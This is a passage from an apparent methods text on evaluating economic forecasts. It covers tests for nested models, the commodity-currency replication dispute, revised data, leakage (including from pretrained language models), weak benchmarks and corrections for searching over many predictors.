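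A firm that pays the quarterly average price could use this pattern, but it doesn't need the exchange rate to do so. If the small model includes the gap between the last daily copper price and the quarter's average, the exchange rate adds nothing.

This problem is central to a dispute about "commodity currencies". Chen, Rogoff and Rossi (2010), in *Can Exchange Rates Forecast Commodity Prices?*, studied Australia, Canada, Chile, New Zealand and South Africa. They argued that currency traders anticipate a country's export earnings, so its exchange rate should predict the prices of the commodities it exports. They used quarterly data up to early 2008, rolling windows of half the sample, and one-quarter-ahead forecasts. They used ENC-NEW to compare the exchange-rate model with three benchmarks: a one-lag autoregression, a no-change forecast, and a constant-growth forecast. The test rejected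 the population null at the 10 per cent level in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

Bork, Rovira Kaltwasser and Sercu (2014) report in *Do Exchange Rates Really Help Forecasting Commodity Prices?* that the original study used end-of-quarter exchange rates but average prices for some of its commodity indices. They collected end-of-month prices for 18 commodities and six exchange rates, and found that currencies and commodities moved together within the month but that neither helped much to predict the other. They attributed much of the original result to averaging, and published this criticism in a journal as *Aggregation bias in tests of the commodity currency hypothesis* (2022).

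The two sides also disagree about what moves commodity prices. Chen and colleagues think prices respond mainly to current supply and demand, while Bork and colleagues point out that traders can store most commodities, so news about the future should affect prices at once. The averaging problem exists whichever side is right. The best check is to repeat the test with end-of-period prices for both series.

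### A benchmark with too few lags

Clark and McCracken's simulations of ENC-NEW showed that a new predictor can act as a proxy for lags of the target that the small model omits. Suppose a series has an autocorrelation of 0.4, and x has a correlation of 0.5 with its current value but contains no other information about the future. The correlation between x and the next value is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so x explains 4 per cent of the variance when the small model contains only a constant, but nothing once that model includes the current value.

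The commodity study shows how much the benchmark matters. Bork, Rovira Kaltwasser and colleagues (2023), in *Exchange Rates do not Predict Commodity Prices*, repeated the original tests on the original data. The table gives the exchange-rate model's MSE divided by that of each benchmark, so a value below 1 means that the exchange-rate model was more accurate. (The replication swaps New Zealand's first two values; the order here follows the original paper.)

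| Country | No change | Constant growth | Autoregression | Clark–West p-value, autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.878 | 0.996 | 1.027 | 0.956 |
| Canada | 1.000 | 1.026 | 1.030 | 0.756 |
| Chile | 0.958 | 0.972 | 0.992 | 0.289 |
| New Zealand | 0.857 | 0.950 | 1.020 | 0.153 |
| South Africa | 0.822 | 1.083 | 1.123 | 0.913 |

South Africa's exchange-rate model had an MSE 18 per cent below that of the no-change forecast but 8 per cent above that of the constant-growth forecast. Commodity prices were rising, and the exchange-rate model contains a constant, which could be enough on its own to beat the no-change forecast. The exchange-rate model was less accurate than the autoregression in four of the five countries.

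Bork and colleagues also found a mistake in the original computer code, which squared a quantity twice and so overstated the significance of the ENC-NEW results. Correcting it reduced the number of significant results from 13 to 6. Only one of the 6, for New Zealand, came from a comparison with the autoregression. It was significant at the 10 per cent level but not at 5 per cent, and the Clark–West test did not confirm it. This is very weak evidence, because five independent tests at the 10 per cent level would produce at least one false rejection 41 per cent of the time.

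Chen, Rogoff and Rossi posted an update online in 2014. According to Bork and colleagues, it added five years of data and apparently corrected the code. It kept the original conclusions but described them as "perhaps more nuanced than we initially recognized". The update also used world commodity indices, which the exchange rates predicted better. When Bork and colleagues tested each currency separately against the update's main index, all five had significant coefficients in the full sample. Other indices gave conflicting results. For 2008 to 2021, none of 15 tests showed exchange rates predicting Moody's commodity index, while 11 showed the index predicting exchange rates.

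With country indices extended to 2021, three of the five currencies passed both ENC-NEW and the Clark–West test against the autoregression. Bork and colleagues then plotted the running total of the loss differential for ten individual commodities. The gains were significant for nine of them, but came almost entirely from the months around the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008. Because the nine results depend so heavily on one crisis, they are much weaker evidence than gains from nine separate episodes would be. The case for commodity currencies as a forecasting tool is therefore weak, although they may have some predictive content.

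A researcher should try one or two more lags and, unless there is a good reason to rule out a trend, include a constant in both models.

### Revised data

Statistical agencies revise many economic series after first publishing them. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis first reported that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 1.4 per cent in the first quarter of 2022, then changed the figure to 1.5 and later to 1.6. A vintage is the version of a series that was available on a particular date. A researcher who downloads only today's vintage gives her models information that no forecaster had when the forecasts would have been made.

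Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, measured how using revised data instead of the data available at the time affects forecasts of US inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They ran eight methods, including a no-change forecast, linear regressions and machine learning, on both versions of the data, with just over 200 forecasts at each horizon.

Most of the differences in accuracy between forecasts made with revised data and those made with real-time data were small. The largest was for a linear regression with nine predictors, forecasting 12 months ahead. Its MSE was 31 per cent below that of the no-change forecast with revised data, but 3 per cent above it with real-time data. The difference between the two versions was not significant in a Diebold–Mariano test (p = 0.32), but the 204 overlapping forecasts cover only 17 separate years, so the test could easily miss a real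 difference.

Using revised rather than real-time data also changed which predictors a model relied on. Agyekum and Obese studied a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, and measured how far each predictor typically moved its three-month forecast. Inflation in the PCE price index, an alternative to the consumer price index, moved the forecast by 0.039 percentage points with real-time data and 0.778 with revised data. They concluded that the model's reliance on PCE inflation was largely due to hindsight.

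That conclusion may be partly wrong. Agyekum and Obese report implausibly large revisions to annual PCE inflation, of up to 11.1 percentage points, even though consumer price inflation peaked at 9.0 per cent in their evaluation period. The agency occasionally changes the base year of the index, and a growth rate is meaningless if it compares figures with different base years. If the real-time PCE series includes such growth rates, it contains errors that no forecaster at the time would have faced, and these could also explain some of the linear regression's poor performance. Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating each growth rate from a single vintage.

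Real-time data also affect the tests themselves. In *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data*, Clark and McCracken (2007) distinguish revisions that add "news", which nobody could have predicted from the first estimate, from revisions that remove "noise", the measurement error in that estimate. They prove that with noisy data the standard statistics for nested models diverge as the sample grows, even when the population null is true.

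Suppose output growth follows an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.5 and shocks of variance 1, and the first estimate of growth contains noise with a variance of 0.2. The researcher estimates the coefficient mostly from revised data, so she gets about 0.5. But she applies it to the latest figure, which is still noisy, so her forecasts react too strongly to that figure. The covariance between the forecast error and the latest figure is −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1, and a slightly lower coefficient would give better forecasts.

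Now she adds a useless predictor, and by chance this lowers the estimated coefficient on past growth by 0.03. The expected value of e₁(e₁ − e₂) is then 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003 in every period. Over 1,000 forecasts this adds about 3 to ENC-NEW, whose 10 per cent critical value for one extra predictor and R = P is 0.98. If the coefficient rises by 0.03 instead, ENC-NEW falls by about 3.

Clark and McCracken derived an alternative statistic that is normally distributed in this case. The problem doesn't arise if the predictors are never revised, as with exchange rates and interest rates, and the researcher either scores the forecasts against final data or uses the same release of the target, such as the first estimate, for both estimation and scoring. An autoregression for output growth doesn't meet these conditions, because its predictor, past output growth, is revised.

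### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date gets into a forecast. It can come from revised data or from smoothing. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, point out that some studies of stock prices smooth the whole price series before training and testing neural networks.

Suppose a price follows a random walk whose daily changes have a standard deviation of 1. The best possible forecast of tomorrow's price has an RMSE of 1. If we replace each price with the average of the five days centred on it, the no-change forecast has an RMSE of only 0.45, because the average changes less from day to day than the price does. Adding the latest change in the smoothed series as a predictor reduces the RMSE to 0.27, because the latest change and the next one share four of their five daily price changes, two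 of which occur after the forecast date. Smoothing and the added predictor have together cut the RMSE by 73 per cent, from 1 to 0.27, without improving forecasts of the actual price.

Choosing a model by its test results is another form of leakage. Neural networks start from random values, so training the same network again gives a slightly different forecast. Sitaula and Opitz trained six versions of one type of network 30 times each to forecast the S&P 500 share index. Each version's average RMSE was higher than the no-change forecast's RMSE of 53.16 index points. But the best of the 180 runs had an RMSE of 52.99, so reporting only that run would have shown an improvement. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that smoothing the target and reporting the best run can together lower the RMSE from about 55 to about 34.

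To detect leakage, a researcher can replace all data after a forecast date with random numbers and rerun the program. The forecast for that date should not change. The check should cover several dates and every step, from downloading the data to choosing the settings.

Accuracy that barely declines with the horizon is a warning sign. In Agyekum and Obese's real-time results, the RMSE of the no-change forecast rises from 0.81 at three months to 1.29 at six. For gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, it rises only from 0.87 to 0.91. This may be a strength of the method, and Agyekum and Obese write that they trained each model only on observations available at the time. But the pattern could also appear if the last training rows included outcomes from after the forecast date, so the random-number check is worth running on their program.

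That check cannot detect leakage in a pretrained language model, because the later information is already in the model. Suppose a researcher gives a model inflation data up to 2021 and asks it to forecast inflation for 2022. If the model's training text runs to 2025, that text probably includes many reports of the inflation surge. Telling the model to ignore later events does not guarantee that they won't influence its forecast.

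The safest test uses only outcomes that became known after the training text ends. For a model trained on text up to December 2025, 2026 provides at most 12 monthly inflation figures, enough to detect only a very large improvement. Updating the model with newer text shortens the record again. Another option is to train a separate model for each forecast date using only earlier text, but this is expensive and may produce weaker models.

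### A weak benchmark

Even without leakage, a forecast can look good because the benchmark is poor. Sitaula and Opitz tested linear regressions and neural networks on the daily closing level of the S&P 500, using 966 trading days from September 2021 to July 2025. Their predictors included interest rates, unemployment and measures of market volatility.

| Forecast | RMSE, index points | Correlation with actual level |
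|---|---|---|
| Last observed price | 53.16 | 0.9973 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | 0.9971 |
| Best single-layer LSTM network | 54.06 | 0.9972 |
| Best multi-layer recurrent network | 53.97 | 0.9972 |

The models in the last three rows were all less accurate than repeating the last price. A study that compared only those three would miss this and conclude that neural networks improve on linear regression. The high correlations are almost meaningless here, because any forecast that stays near the last price will follow the index closely over four years. The networks did worse than repeating the last price even though Sitaula and Opitz picked the best ones by their results on the test period, which gave the networks an advantage.

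They also averaged the forecasts of ten copies of each of two networks and compared each average with the last price. The Diebold–Mariano test gave p-values of 0.178 and 0.250, so it did not establish that the last price was better either.

The right benchmark depends on the target. For asset prices it is usually the last observed price, for stock returns the historical average, and for a seasonal series the value from the same month a year earlier. For inflation or output growth, a researcher should include an autoregression and, if possible, a survey of professional forecasters. The researcher should choose the benchmarks before seeing the results and report the comparison with each one.

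### Searching over many predictors

Suppose a researcher tests 100 possible predictors of inflation, one at a time, at the 5 per cent level. Five of them are useful, and the test detects a useful predictor 60 per cent of the time. On average she will find 3 useful predictors and 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 useless ones, so about 61 per cent of her significant results will be false.

The same arithmetic applies to smaller studies. Agyekum and Obese compared four machine-learning methods with a standard regression on inflation and unemployment at three horizons, a total of 12 tests. Only one was significant at the 10 per cent level, with a p-value of 0.097. Chance alone would produce 1.2 such results on average.

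The best result from a search over predictors has to exceed a higher critical value, as in a search over windows. For a single one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the normal critical value is 1.645. For the largest of 10 independent statistics it is 2.57, and for the largest of 100 it is 3.28. Real predictors are usually correlated, so these values are often too strict, and a bootstrap can account for the correlation.

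Halbert White's "reality check", published in 2000, does this for the average loss differentials between one benchmark and many competing forecasts. But it requires at least one competing model that does not contain the benchmark, as Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Reality Checks and Comparisons of Nested Predictive Models*, explain. Otherwise every loss differential is degenerate under the population null, so they developed a different bootstrap for the largest value of ENC-NEW, ENC-T, MSE-F or MSE-T. For one-step forecasts it works as follows:

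1. Estimate a model that includes all the candidate predictors, and save its residuals.
2. Randomize these residuals with the wild bootstrap described earlier.
3. Add the results to the fitted values of the small model. This creates an artificial target that none of the candidates helps to predict.
4. Repeat the forecasting exercise for every competing model, using the actual predictors, and record the largest statistic.
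5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. Reject the population null at the 5 per cent level if the largest statistic in the real data is above the 95th percentile of these values.

Because the predictors keep their actual values, the bootstrap preserves the correlations between them. Adding 50 near-copies of one predictor hardly raises the critical value, whereas adding 50 unrelated predictors raises it considerably. A rejection means that at least one model has predictive content, but other models with high statistics may have none.

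The spread of ENC-NEW depends on the size of the model. With R = P under the recursive scheme, its standard deviation under the population null is about 0.8 for one extra predictor and 2.9 for twelve. If the search mixes models of both sizes, the large ones will mostly determine the critical value, and the statistic for a single useful predictor may fail to reach it. The researcher can avoid this by searching only among models of the same size or by using ENC-T, whose spread depends much less on model size.

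No bootstrap can correct for models that the researcher tried but left out of the calculation.

### Practical controls

A placebo predictor tests the whole procedure at once. The researcher generates an artificial predictor with the same autocorrelation as the real one but no connection to the target, then runs the complete analysis. If she does this 1,000 times with a test at the 5 per cent level, she should get about 50 rejections. A count below 36 or above 64 suggests an error in the code, the wrong critical value or an uncorrected search. This check would probably have exposed the double squaring in the commodity study.

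An unrelated placebo won't reveal the effects of averaging or missing lags, because these affect only predictors that move together with the target. For averaging, the researcher can simulate two daily random walks with correlated changes, average one as the published data are averaged, and take end-of-period values of the other. For missing lags, the placebo can be the current value of the target plus random noise. In both cases, a high rejection rate means the small model needs more information about the target's own past, such as its last daily price or another lag.

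If end-of-period prices or old vintages exist for only part of the record, the researcher can run the test on that part twice, with and without them. This separates the effect of changing the data from the effect of shortening the sample. If the forecast gain appears without them but disappears with them, it was probably mechanical.

A researcher can also reserve the last part of the record until she has fixed the predictors, lags, benchmark, window length and test. The reserved sample works only once, because if she changes any of these after seeing the result, she has used the sample to choose them. Reserving data also lowers the test's power, and it doesn't protect against gains that come from averaging, revised data or a language model whose training data included the outcomes.

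Publishing forecasts before the outcomes are known protects against leakage, hindsight in the data and hidden searches on past results. But a quarterly forecaster needs ten years to build a record of 40 forecasts this way.
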